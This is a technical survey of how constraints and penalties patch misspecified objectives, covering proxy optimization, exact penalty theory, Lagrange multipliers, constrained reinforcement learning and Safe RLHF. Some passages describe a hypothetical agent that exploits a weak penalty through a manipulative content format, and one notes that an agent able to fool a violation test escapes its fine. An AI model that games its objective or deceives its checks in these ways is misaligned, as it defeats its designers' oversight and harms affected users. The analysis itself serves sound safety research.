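# Formal models of adding constraints and penalties to a misspecified objective

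## Incomplete objectives and two ways to patch them

An optimizer searches for the outcome that scores highest on an objective, which is a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Ranking algorithms and trained AI agents are optimizers, and so, more loosely, are firms facing a tax code. People who write objectives nearly always leave something out, because they did not think of it or could not measure it. When the omission turns out to cause harm, they usually keep the objective and add a *patch* to it, such as a fine for the harm or a rule against it. Researchers in optimization theory, economics and AI safety have each worked out parts of what patches do, and their conclusions do not obviously agree.

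Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer by how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. At zero optimizing power, the probabilities are unchanged. As power rises, the expected value of the target function never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states that score close to the maximum. One of their examples multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the state's score and k is the optimizing power, then rescales the results to sum to one. The definition applies to any target function, so more power brings more of what the function measures, whether or not that is good. The calculations below use the limiting case, an agent that finds the exact maximum.

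### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model that describes the world as a list of numerical attributes, with more of each always better. The designer's *true utility* depends on every attribute. Physical limits rule out some combinations of attributes, and the rest form the *feasible set*. At the edge of that set, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The agent's only connection to what the designer values is a *proxy objective*, which is a function of only some of the attributes. The others are *omitted attributes*. Lowering one of them does not reduce the proxy objective, and it frees resources for the attributes that the proxy includes.

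The omission often happens because designers choose objectives that are easy to measure. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, which found a mismatch between the content users were shown and the values they said they held. The feed ranks posts largely by engagement, such as reading time, reposts and replies. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, attributes this choice to engagement being easy to measure.

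An objective can go wrong in several ways, including by leaving attributes out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) examines when maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth calls an objective that ignores some attributes a "subset proxy", and distinguishes it from a proxy that covers everything but too simply and from one that tracks something merely correlated with value. Patches mostly address subset proxies, when someone notices an attribute that the objective ignored and protects it.

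### A ranking system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that ranks content. Its rankings affect advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the attributes must satisfy A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The lower bound of zero on each attribute, the starting point and the results computed below are illustrative additions to their example.

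The system starts at (1, 5, 5, 7), in the order A, B, C, D, with a true utility of 18. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true utility of 20. Equal values are best because the squares in the constraint make each additional unit of an attribute use up more of the limit than the last. An agent that maximizes only A moves to (10, 0, 0, 0), where the true utility is 10.

True utility can rise before it falls. Suppose the agent gradually raises A and shrinks B, C and D in proportion to make room. True utility climbs from 18 to about 19.8 as A reaches 5, then falls, dropping below its starting value once A passes roughly 8.2 and ending at 10. It follows the same general pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, where the proxy objective contains both revenue and engagement quality. A designer who saw only the early rise would have good evidence that the proxy was working.

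Including all four attributes in the objective would not be enough either. An agent given 10A + B + C + D, which rewards all four but overweights revenue, settles near (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), a state worth about 12.8. Cross and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A state is *Pareto-optimal* if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible set is bounded and even one Pareto-optimal state is bad for people, then some objective that increases in every attribute will lead a strong enough optimizer to a state at least as bad.

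### Protecting well-being: one limit and two charges

Suppose the designer sees well-being collapse and decides to protect D at its starting level of 7. The two broad kinds of patch are constraints and penalties. Penalties take two forms, which people easily confuse.

The limit is a *hard constraint*, so the agent maximizes A only over outcomes with D ≥ 7. Meeting this floor uses 49 of the available 100, and the agent puts the remaining 51 into A. The result is (7.14, 0, 0, 7), worth about 14.1. That is better than 10 but much worse than the starting value of 18, because nothing protects B or C.

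A *violation penalty* keeps every outcome available but subtracts from the objective in proportion to how far D falls below 7. The agent maximizes A − w × max(0, 7 − D), where w is a weight that the designer picks. The penalty is zero whenever D is 7 or more.

A *weighted sum* rewards D itself. The agent maximizes A + wD, and the number 7 appears nowhere in the formula.

Here is where each charge leads. B and C are zero throughout.

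| Weight w | Optimum with the violation penalty | Optimum with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A = 8.94, D = 4.47 (worth 13.4) | A = 8.94, D = 4.47 (worth 13.4) |
| 0.98 | A = 7.14, D = 7.00 (worth 14.1) | A = 7.14, D = 7.00 (worth 14.1) |
| 2 | A = 7.14, D = 7.00 (worth 14.1) | A = 4.47, D = 8.94 (worth 13.4) |
| 10 | A = 7.14, D = 7.00 (worth 14.1) | A = 1.00, D = 9.95 (worth 10.9) |

At low weights the two formulas select the same outcome because, below the floor, −w(7 − D) equals wD minus a constant, and a constant does not change which outcome is best. Above the floor the violation penalty is zero, so D stays at 7 for any weight above about 0.98. The weighted sum, however, keeps rewarding increases in D. With a weight of 10, it leads the agent to give up nearly all its revenue for well-being that the designer never asked for, and true utility is barely higher than with no patch.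 At least in this example, a designer can therefore err on the high side when weighting a violation penalty, but has to get the weight exactly right when using a weighted sum.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) draw this distinction in *Position*. They argue against penalties in deep learning that take the form of fixed weighted sums, and they expressly exempt the classical methods that penalize violations. Because both are called penalties, two people who disagree about whether penalties work can both be right if they mean different formulas.

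Violation penalties also differ from hard constraints, although the table doesn't show it. Suppose that revenue becomes three times as valuable, so the agent maximizes 3A instead of A. Under a violation penalty with a weight of 2, the optimum moves to about (8.32, 0, 0, 5.55), because the agent now gains more from the violation than it loses to the penalty. Under the hard constraint, D stays at 7 because no amount of reward can make a violation acceptable.

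The ranking formulas that Twitter and its successor X have published are weighted sums. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called Twitter's release of its engagement formula a first for a major social media platform. The formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action a user might take on a post by a weight, then adds up the results. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the same structure in the code that X announced in January 2026, with negative weights on predicted blocks, mutes and reports. A negative weight on reports lowers a post's score from the first expected report onwards, and the formula sets no acceptable level of reports. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set the weights and attached them to the values that a post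 expresses. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. A weighted sum can therefore change the outcome, but it is much less clear whether it can bring the outcome to a level chosen in advance.

### What a limit costs at the margin

The floor D ≥ 7 is a *binding constraint* because the optimum lies on it and relaxing it would change the optimum. If the floor drops from 7 to 6.99, the agent can raise A from 7.1414 to 7.1512, a gain of 0.0098 for a relaxation of 0.01, or about 0.98 per unit. That rate is the floor's *Lagrange multiplier*, the amount the best achievable objective would rise per unit of relaxation. *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter from LINDO Systems, uses a more economic name for it, "dual price".

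Every limit in a problem has its own multiplier. The limit of 100 on the sum of squares also binds, and raising it to 101 would add about 0.07 to A. An additional limit of 9 on A would have a multiplier of zero, because A is below 9 at the optimum and loosening the limit would change nothing.

A multiplier measures cost in units of the proxy objective, here revenue. It carries no information about engagement quality or diversity, so the designer cannot use it alone to judge whether the limit is a good one. That judgment requires true utility, in which a unit of D is worth exactly as much as a unit of A. At the margin, the floor costs 0.98 and protects 1, so it is barely worth having.

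The value 0.98 is also the weight at which the weighted sum reaches D = 7. This follows from a general rule that Ramirez and colleagues state for convex problems, which are roughly those where any blend of two feasible outcomes is itself feasible and the objective has no separate peaks to get stuck on. In these problems, if the weights equal the multipliers, the constrained optimum is among the weighted sum's best outcomes. Designers rarely know the multipliers beforehand, so the Lagrangian method, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their main illustration, searches for them during the optimization. It typically starts the weight at zero, raises it while the agent breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The agent faces a weighted sum at any one moment, but the stated limit determines how the weight changes.

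### Decisions that unfold over time

So far the agent has made a single choice. A real ranking system chooses again at every visit, and what it shows today affects what users do tomorrow. The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It specifies the possible situations ("states"), the actions available, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less.

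A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) assigns each action a cost as well as a reward. In the version set out in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent may use only policies whose expected total cost is at most a threshold d. For the ranking system, the reward could be revenue and the cost any shortfall in well-being. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, whose publisher, Routledge, describes the setting as one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

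Multipliers carry over directly, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common recipe, which is to subtract from the expected reward a multiplier times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds d, find the policy that maximizes the result, and choose the multiplier that makes this maximum as small as possible. This standard form limits only the expected cost, so a policy can respect the limit and still do badly on particular days. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* combines this form with others in the example of a self-driving vehicle, which has a fuel limit that must hold at every moment, an emissions limit that must hold only on average, and a limit on the risk of wear and tear.

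### Four views of patching

On one view, a violation penalty leads the agent to the same outcome as a hard constraint once the penalty's weight passes some finite threshold. A second view, held by Ramirez and colleagues, is that requirements should be hard limits rather than weighted penalties, because others can check a stated level but not a weight. A third is that an incomplete patch leaves other ways to cause the harm, since an agent barred from one harmful strategy moves to the nearest one still open. Theorems on omitted attributes support a similar conclusion. The last view is that designers should limit how hard the agent optimizes, as Cross and colleagues favour, or update or halt the proxy as results come in, an approach discussed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Neth.

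These positions conflict less than they seem to. For instance, the claim about large penalties concerns violation penalties, while the complaint about prices concerns weighted sums. Real disagreements remain, and mathematics can settle some of them: whether any fixed weights produce the trade-off the designer wants, what a limit on an average permits that a limit on a probability or a worst case would not, and which attributes the agent sacrifices when a patch covers only some of the omitted ones. It is harder to say whether a designer can predict the agent's best response well enough to choose rules that account for it. That depends partly on evidence about whether people and firms facing a threshold end up right at it, and whether trained AI systems behave anything like the exact maximizers in the models.

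## The view that a large enough penalty works as a prohibition

When a violation penalty has a low weight, the agent breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more than the penalty subtracts, which is a common complaint about penalties. Above a certain finite weight, every violation loses the agent more than it gains, so the best outcome under the penalty is the same as the best outcome under the hard constraint. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*, and the smallest weight above which it is exact is its *threshold weight*.

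Exactness is useful because it replaces a constrained problem with a single unconstrained one, as Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen explain in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025). Standard training methods for AI agents maximize one number, so a designer who can express a prohibition as part of that number can keep the training method almost unchanged.

### The theorem for convex problems

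*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), a paper on training agents under constraints, proves the convex version in a few lines. The agent maximizes f(x) over a convex set of available outcomes, subject to a limit g(x) ≤ b. The objective f is concave, so a blend of two outcomes scores at least as well as the average of their scores. The cost g is convex, so a blend costs no more than the average of their costs. The theorem also needs *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one available outcome with g(x) < b. In the ranking example, f is revenue, the limit is 7 − D ≤ 0, and any state with D = 8 meets Slater's condition.

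Under these assumptions, the limit has a finite Lagrange multiplier λ. The constrained optimum also maximizes f(x) − λ(g(x) − b) over all available outcomes, including those that break the limit. For any weight w above λ, the penalized objective f(x) − w × max(0, g(x) − b) has the same maximizers as the constrained problem.

To prove it, take any outcome x that breaks the limit. Since w is larger than λ and g(x) − b is positive,

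f(x) − w(g(x) − b) < f(x) − λ(g(x) − b) ≤ f(z).

The second inequality holds because z maximizes the middle expression, which equals f(z) at z. The two are equal there because either z lies on the limit, so g(z) − b is zero, or the limit does not bind and λ is zero. Every violation therefore scores worse than z. Outcomes that respect the limit incur no penalty, so the agent ranks them by f alone, and z is the best of them.

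Zhou and Lange show in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2018) that when several limits share one penalty weight, the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier. They also show that in nonconvex problems, a local optimum of the constrained problem is still a local optimum of the penalized one under an extra condition on curvature.

### Charging for a shortfall in well-being

The threshold weight can be computed directly for the ranking system. With B and C at zero, the agent's maximum revenue is A = √(100 − D²), so raising D lowers revenue at a rate of D/A. While D is below the floor of 7, raising it also lowers the violation penalty at a rate of w. The agent therefore raises D until D/A equals w, which gives D = 10w/√(1 + w²). D reaches 7 when w equals the floor's multiplier, 7/√51 (about 0.98), and stays there at larger weights.

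The result depends on the shape of the penalty. A designer might instead penalize the square of the shortfall, so that the agent maximizes A − w(7 − D)² below the floor, or apply the same fixed penalty to any D below 7. The table gives the level of D that the agent chooses under each penalty.

| Weight, or size of the flat fine | Violation penalty | Squared penalty | Flat fine |
|---|---|---|---|
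| 0.5 | 4.47 | 6.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.77 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 6.95 | 7 |
| 100 | 7 | 6.995 | 7 |

The squared penalty gets close to 7 at quite low weights but never reaches it. When the shortfall is small its square is tiny, so closing the remaining gap would reduce the agent's revenue while barely reducing the penalty. At high weights the remaining shortfall is about 0.98/(2w), so halving it takes twice the weight. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) attributes the difference to a kink in the violation penalty, which starts to rise at a nonzero rate as soon as the agent crosses the limit, whereas the squared penalty has a slope of zero there.

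*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives the general argument. A penalty is at its minimum wherever the limit holds, so if it is also smooth, its slope at the constrained optimum must be zero, whatever its weight. The agent then has the same incentives at that point as it would with no penalty, and it moves away unless it would have stopped there anyway.

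The flat fine is the same for any violation, so an agent that breaks the limit has no reason to stop short of taking revenue of 10 and letting well-being fall to zero. An agent that complies earns √51, or 7.14, which is 2.86 less. The agent therefore breaks the limit and pays the fine if it is below 2.86, and complies if it is higher. Tax economists call this threshold a notch, because the total due jumps there, and they call the violation penalty's threshold a kink, because only the rate changes.

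A formula from Dolgopolik covers all these cases. For each outcome that breaks the limit, it divides the amount by which the outcome's objective exceeds that of the constrained optimum by the measured violation. The threshold weight is the least upper bound of this ratio over all such outcomes, and the penalty is exact if and only if the threshold is finite. With the violation penalty, the ratio is 0.41 at D = 0 and rises towards 0.98 as D approaches 7. A flat fine counts every violation as 1, so its threshold is the largest gain, 2.86. Squaring the shortfall makes the denominator shrink faster than the gain as D approaches 7, so the ratio grows without bound.

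### From Courant to current theory

Abbasov (2026), in *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control*, traces penalty functions to Richard Courant, who used them in 1943 to study constrained motions. In the 1960s they became a common way to solve constrained problems numerically. Zhou and Lange describe the classical procedure, which puts increasing weight on squared constraint violations and recovers the constrained solution only as that weight tends to infinity. Eremin and Zangwill introduced exact penalties, also in the 1960s. Pietrzykowski in 1969, and Han and Mangasarian in 1979, developed the theory for nonlinear problems more generally.

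Zhou and Lange built an algorithm that relies on the finite threshold. It starts from the unconstrained optimum, raises the penalty weight, and tracks the solution as it reaches each constraint and moves along it. One of their examples fits a concave curve to 100 noisy data points. At weight zero, the fit reproduces the data. As the weight rises, the fit gradually becomes concave, and it is fully so at a finite weight. A statistician may prefer one of the intermediate fits to either the unconstrained fit or the fully concave one.

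Many optimization methods rely on smooth slopes and have difficulty with kinks, and much later work tries to avoid them. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025), a survey of methods that combine multipliers with penalties, reports that quadratic penalty terms often have no finite threshold, while kinked ones such as the absolute value have one under mild conditions. But penalties that contain an extra parameter besides the weight can be both smooth and exact. Dolgopolik studies these in a companion paper, *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018).

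### When no finite weight is enough

No finite penalty weight works as a prohibition when the gain from a small violation grows faster than the designer's measure of it. Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints*, gives an example where violating a limit by y improves the objective by y, but the measured violation is only y². With weight w, the agent's net gain is y − wy², which is positive for every y between 0 and 1/w. The best violation is 1/(2w), which shrinks as the weight rises but never reaches zero. The example comes from problems that require another optimizer to have done as well as it can, where the natural measure of violation is a product of two quantities that shrink together. Taking the square root of the measure makes the penalty wy, so any weight above 1 is enough to rule out violations.

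The general requirement is what Wang calls an error bound, meaning that the distance from any outcome to the nearest compliant one is at most some constant c times the measured violation. If moving one unit of distance changes the objective by at most L, any weight above cL makes the penalty exact. For the ranking system, with distance measured in terms of A and D, L is 1 and c is 1.40. A designer who knew only these two bounds would choose a weight of just over 1.40 instead of 0.98. Overshooting the threshold does not change the optimum. Wang also shows that, on a bounded set and for a very broad class of functions, some root of the measured violation always gives an exact penalty, but the proof does not identify which root.

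Slater's condition can also fail, which happens when the limit is as strict as possible. As the designer raises the floor on well-being, the threshold weight rises from 0.98 for a floor of 7 to 2.06 for a floor of 9 and 7.02 for a floor of 9.9. A floor of 10 permits only one state, with D = 10 and everything else at zero, and no state exceeds the floor. No finite weight is then enough to enforce it. At a weight of 10, the agent settles at A = 1.00 and D = 9.95, because at the physical maximum a tiny reduction in well-being frees a lot of attention for revenue. Even at a weight of 100, revenue is about 0.10.

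Slater's condition is one of several *constraint qualifications*, which rule out degenerate limits of this sort. Abbasov proposes a version that does not need smooth constraints. Roughly, it requires that from any outcome that breaks the limit slightly, the measured violation falls in some direction at a fixed positive rate or faster. Near the floor of 10, the rate drops to zero, so the condition fails.

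Unbounded rewards cause a different problem, which is that a penalty can deter small violations but not huge ones. In one of Dolgopolik's examples, breaking a limit by x gains the agent x² + 2x. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 10x, which exceeds the gain for violations smaller than 8 but is less than the gain for all larger ones. Raising the weight only raises this crossing point. This is why *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians* (2025) defines one threshold for a penalty that is exact near a particular solution and another for a penalty that is exact everywhere.

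A bounded reward does not fully solve this if violation is measured badly enough. Dolgopolik gives an example where the reward from violating is bounded, but the measured violation shrinks as the agent goes further past the limit. With a penalty weight of 10, the agent's best outcome is 400 units past the limit, and with a weight of 20 it is 1,600 units past, so the heavier penalty makes the real violation worse. Something similar could happen on a platform that measured lost well-being by counting complaints, if the users who suffered most left and stopped complaining. Dolgopolik proves that when the set of available outcomes is closed and bounded, and the functions involved have no problematic jumps, a penalty that is exact near every constrained optimum is exact everywhere. Jiao and colleagues look for conditions that guarantee the same result on unbounded sets.

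Most failures of exactness are milder than this. If the agent can gain at most G by breaking the limit, it will never accept a penalty larger than G, so the measured violation at the optimum is at most G/w. The designer can make this bound as small as needed by raising w. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a violation penalty to the fine-tuning of language models. Their penalty applies only when the model's preference for one possible next word over another is below a level set by the original model. They acknowledge that any finite weight can leave some violations, and they derive a bound of the same form, in which the total violation is at most the sum of the improvement in the main training objective and a tolerance, divided by the weight.

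### Charging for failure over time

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, designers often subtract a large number from the reward when the agent fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when this practice is mathematically justified. The difficulty is that failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The agent may collect reward in the meantime, and it discounts the penalty because it comes later.

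If failure follows within some bounded time once it has become unavoidable, some finite penalty is provably enough to make the optimal policies avoid failure wherever it can be avoided. Those policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy could, and any larger penalty has the same effect.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives an explicit size for the charge. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max at each step, that the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor γ, and that failure arrives at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable. After failing, the agent receives −C at every step forever. The best case for an unsafe action is then H steps at r_max followed by −C, and the worst case for a safe one is r_min forever. Comparing the two shows that the agent always prefers safety if

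C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 when H is 10, 1.73 when H is 100 and about 151 when H is 500. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in their formula. They warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty, and note that designers often cannot compute the smallest penalty that would work.

The guarantee applies only when the permitted rate of failure is zero. If the designer tolerates some failures, adding a fixed penalty per failure makes the objective a weighted sum of reward and failures, and Massiani and colleagues show that some policies that are optimal for this sum can exceed the permitted rate.

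### Setting the weight

A designer who wants to use a penalty as a prohibition needs an upper bound on how much the agent can gain per unit of measured violation. In convex problems, any penalty weight above the multiplier is large enough, but the multiplier depends on the solution, which is not yet known. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) describes two usual approaches, which are to assume that a large enough weight is known or to adjust the weight while solving the problem. Some methods that adjust the weight estimate the multipliers from simplified versions of the problem. The paper develops its own updating rule because none of the published ones suited the problems it studies, which have random elements.

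A very large penalty does no harm at the optimum, but it can make the optimum harder for the agent to find. Massiani and colleagues point out that it can discourage exploration and make the problem numerically unstable, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable in practice.

Search can also fail because exactness concerns only the global optimum. Wang warns that the penalized problem may have local optima that break the limit. With the flat fine, for example, small increases in D from the state with A = 10 and D = 0 lose revenue and leave the fine unchanged. An agent that improves only by small steps stays there however large the fine is, even though compliance would be far better.

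Exactness is a property of the penalized optimum and does not guarantee that a trained policy reaches it. Milosevic and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated movement and navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on expected cost and a violation penalty with a weight of 30. While an agent's cost was below 25, the penalty applied from a stricter threshold, which rose towards 25 as the cost rose. Average final cost was below 25 on six of the tasks, but it was 37.9 and 53.4 on the other two.

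The threshold also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the designer has set the weight at 1.5, above the threshold of 0.98, and a more capable agent then discovers a manipulative format that escapes the old limit on attention. The format yields revenue of 16 with well-being at 2. The gain over compliance is 8.86 for a violation of 5, so the threshold rises to 1.77. At a weight of 1.5, the agent switches to the new format because it nets 16 − 7.5 = 8.5, compared with 7.14 for compliance. A hard floor at 7 would still have excluded the format. The designer could not detect this change from the multiplier, because relaxing the floor slightly still raises revenue by 0.98 per unit.

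Greater capability can also lower the threshold. If the agent instead learned to use attention so well that the limit of 100 became 400, it could earn 18.7 while complying, and the threshold would fall to 0.37. According to Dolgopolik's formula, discovering an outcome that breaks the limit can raise the threshold but not lower it, while discovering one that complies can lower it but not raise it. The designer therefore has to worry about agents whose ability to profit from violations improves faster than their ability to profit within the rules.

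Defenders of penalties have a good answer to this, which is to cap the reward. If the objective counts revenue only up to 20, and revenue cannot be negative, no violation can gain more than 20. A flat fine above 20 then deters every violation, as long as at least one permitted outcome is available. The designer can add a second penalty that grows with the size of the violation, so that an agent learning by small steps has a reason to move back towards the limit. The designer still needs a reliable test of whether the agent broke the limit, since an agent that can fool the test avoids the fine.

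## The view that requirements should be limits, not prices

Ramirez and colleagues object to weighted sums with fixed weights because the level the designer wants doesn't appear in the formula. Their argument concerns non-negotiable requirements. If a model has to fit into a phone's memory, for example, extra accuracy cannot make up for its being too large. In nonconvex problems there may be no weight that gives the desired outcome, but most of their argument applies even when a suitable weight exists.

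### Levels and exchange rates

A designer can write a limit, such as D ≥ 7, directly in the units used to measure well-being, whereas a weight is an exchange rate between well-being and revenue, and the designer has to train the system to find out what level results. In the ranking example, a weight of 0.98 gives well-being of 7. The same weight gives 7.7 if the limit on attention rises from 100 to 121, and 6.3 if it falls to 81. The floor of 7 would not need to change in either case. Ramirez and colleagues add that changing a weight often has a nonlinear effect, that a weight suited to one task may fail on another, and that designers with several requirements have to choose all the weights jointly.

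*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about training video game characters, found that designing rewards by hand becomes much harder as the desired behaviour gets more complex. In slides on the work, Roy, Girgis and colleagues show the reward growing from A to A + B to A + B + C as designers add requirements. They instead give each unwanted event a cost of one when it happens and zero otherwise. The average cost is then the event's frequency, so a designer can require the event to happen at most 1% of the time.

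Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability does not depend on how hard the tuning is. Suppose a team has to keep a classifier's fairness gap at zero. Lowering the weight on the gap improves accuracy and looks like ordinary tuning, and if the team reports only accuracy, outsiders don't learn how large the gap has become. Under a constraint, the team would have to visibly change the specification by raising the permitted gap above zero, and outsiders could check whether the classifier meets the stated limit. But this works only if they can see the specification, since a company that keeps its thresholds private can relax them as quietly as it can lower a weight.

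### How the multiplier finds its value

For the floor on well-being, the Lagrangian method works as follows:

1. Set the multiplier λ to zero, so that the agent initially maximizes revenue alone.
2. Let the agent improve A + λ(D − 7) for a while.
3. Measure the shortfall, 7 − D, which is negative if well-being is above the floor.
4. Add the shortfall, times a small step size, to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
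5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier can settle at a positive value only if well-being is exactly 7. The designer still has to choose the step size, but this choice affects how well the method solves the problem, not the problem itself. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the agent cannot meet the limit. With an impossible floor of 11, for instance, the shortfall would be at least 1 in every round.

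The method can overshoot because agents take time to respond. Suppose the ranking system moves well-being, in each round, one fifth of the way towards the level that is best for the system at the current multiplier. Well-being starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The table compares the plain method with a damped version, which from the second round onwards also adds 0.3 times the change in the shortfall since the previous round.

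| Round | Plain: multiplier | Plain: well-being | Damped: multiplier | Damped: well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 4.78 | 1.14 | 4.14 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 7.42 | 1.16 | 6.18 |
| 14 | 1.83 | 8.59 | 1.03 | 7.00 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 7.89 | 0.98 | 7.04 |
| 28 | 0.87 | 6.61 | 0.98 | 7.00 |

The plain multiplier is 0.1 times the running total of shortfalls. When well-being first passes 7, the multiplier is about two and a half times its correct value, and it can fall to that value only if well-being stays above the floor long enough to cancel most of the total. Meanwhile the agent gives up revenue unnecessarily. By round 20 the multiplier is correct but well-being is still above the floor, so the multiplier keeps falling and the agent breaks the limit again. The damped multiplier starts to fall in round 7, when well-being is only 5.4, because the shortfall is shrinking quickly.

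*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reported that, with the plain method, the constrained quantity overshot or oscillated in most of the simulated robot tasks it tried, and borrowed this kind of damping from control engineering. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) tested it on an image classifier in which each layer could keep at most 30% of its connections. The plain method left every layer between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, with test accuracy of 84.1%. With damping, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%. However, the extra term amplifies noise in the measured violation. In a fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues had to average the measurements over time to keep the multipliers stable.

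Damping also makes the method more like the penalties it is meant to replace. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that, for the simple one-step updates common in deep learning, using damped multipliers is equivalent to using a multiplier together with a quadratic penalty on violations.

### Fixed weights against learned multipliers

Ramirez and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small problem. A linear classifier has to separate 400 points, 200 in each class, while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Since only half of the points belong to class 0, meeting the target lowers accuracy. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, both as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

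No fixed weight hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of the 20 step sizes, 15 hit the target, and the other five (one of which was zero) were too small for the multiplier to bring the average to the target in time. Accuracy was 84% at the target and 74% with the nearest fixed weight, which overshot to an average of 75%.

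Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works, and the learned multiplier settled in that range, at 1.83. So the experiment is evidence that step sizes are easier to choose than weights, but it does not show that the fixed-weight approach must fail here. The accuracy gap is also between models at different levels of the constrained quantity, so at least some of it comes from overshooting. Ramirez and colleagues did not test a violation penalty, and if the exactness results apply to this problem, many of the larger weights would have worked with one.

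Their second experiment measures how much training it takes to find a suitable penalty weight. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Starting from two weights that kept 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections, they repeatedly tried a weight in between and reached 50.5% on the seventh training run. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so overshooting did little visible harm on this easy task. The drawback was the repeated training, since a constrained method can reach such a target in one run. In their timing tests, updating a multiplier made a run 1.6% slower on the digit network and 5.2% slower on the small classifier.

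### Language models trained under limits

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. A single score must cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the two often conflict.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, then trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second. They first limited the cost of every response, but relaxed this to a limit on the average cost because the strict version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A learned multiplier adjusted the balance between reward and cost during training. They also trained models with the weight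 fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

After three rounds of training, harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The procedure also included new data and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, so this result does not isolate the effect of the multiplier. Their limit is also harder to interpret than a memory budget, because it applies to the score of a learned cost model plus an adjustable constant, and neither has natural units. A developer could change that constant and call it tuning, which is what Ramirez and colleagues say about weights.

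Later papers extend the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates a response, leaving its parameters unchanged. Other papers use limits with clearer units. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, covers agents that work within different spending budgets and gives each budget its own multiplier, tied to the probability of overspending.

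In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit the average length of a reasoning model's answers to a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They first penalized length in the usual Lagrangian way, which rewards shortening even answers already within the budget, and the model's answers became extremely short. They therefore penalized only tokens above the budget and kept adjusting the multiplier according to the average length. In effect, they use a violation penalty whose weight the algorithm learns.

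They also cap the multiplier. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and answers of up to 4,000, a multiplier above 1 could make a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one. In one experiment, average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell by only 0.78 percentage points. That average was still above the 2,000-token budget, although the tests allowed much longer answers than training did.

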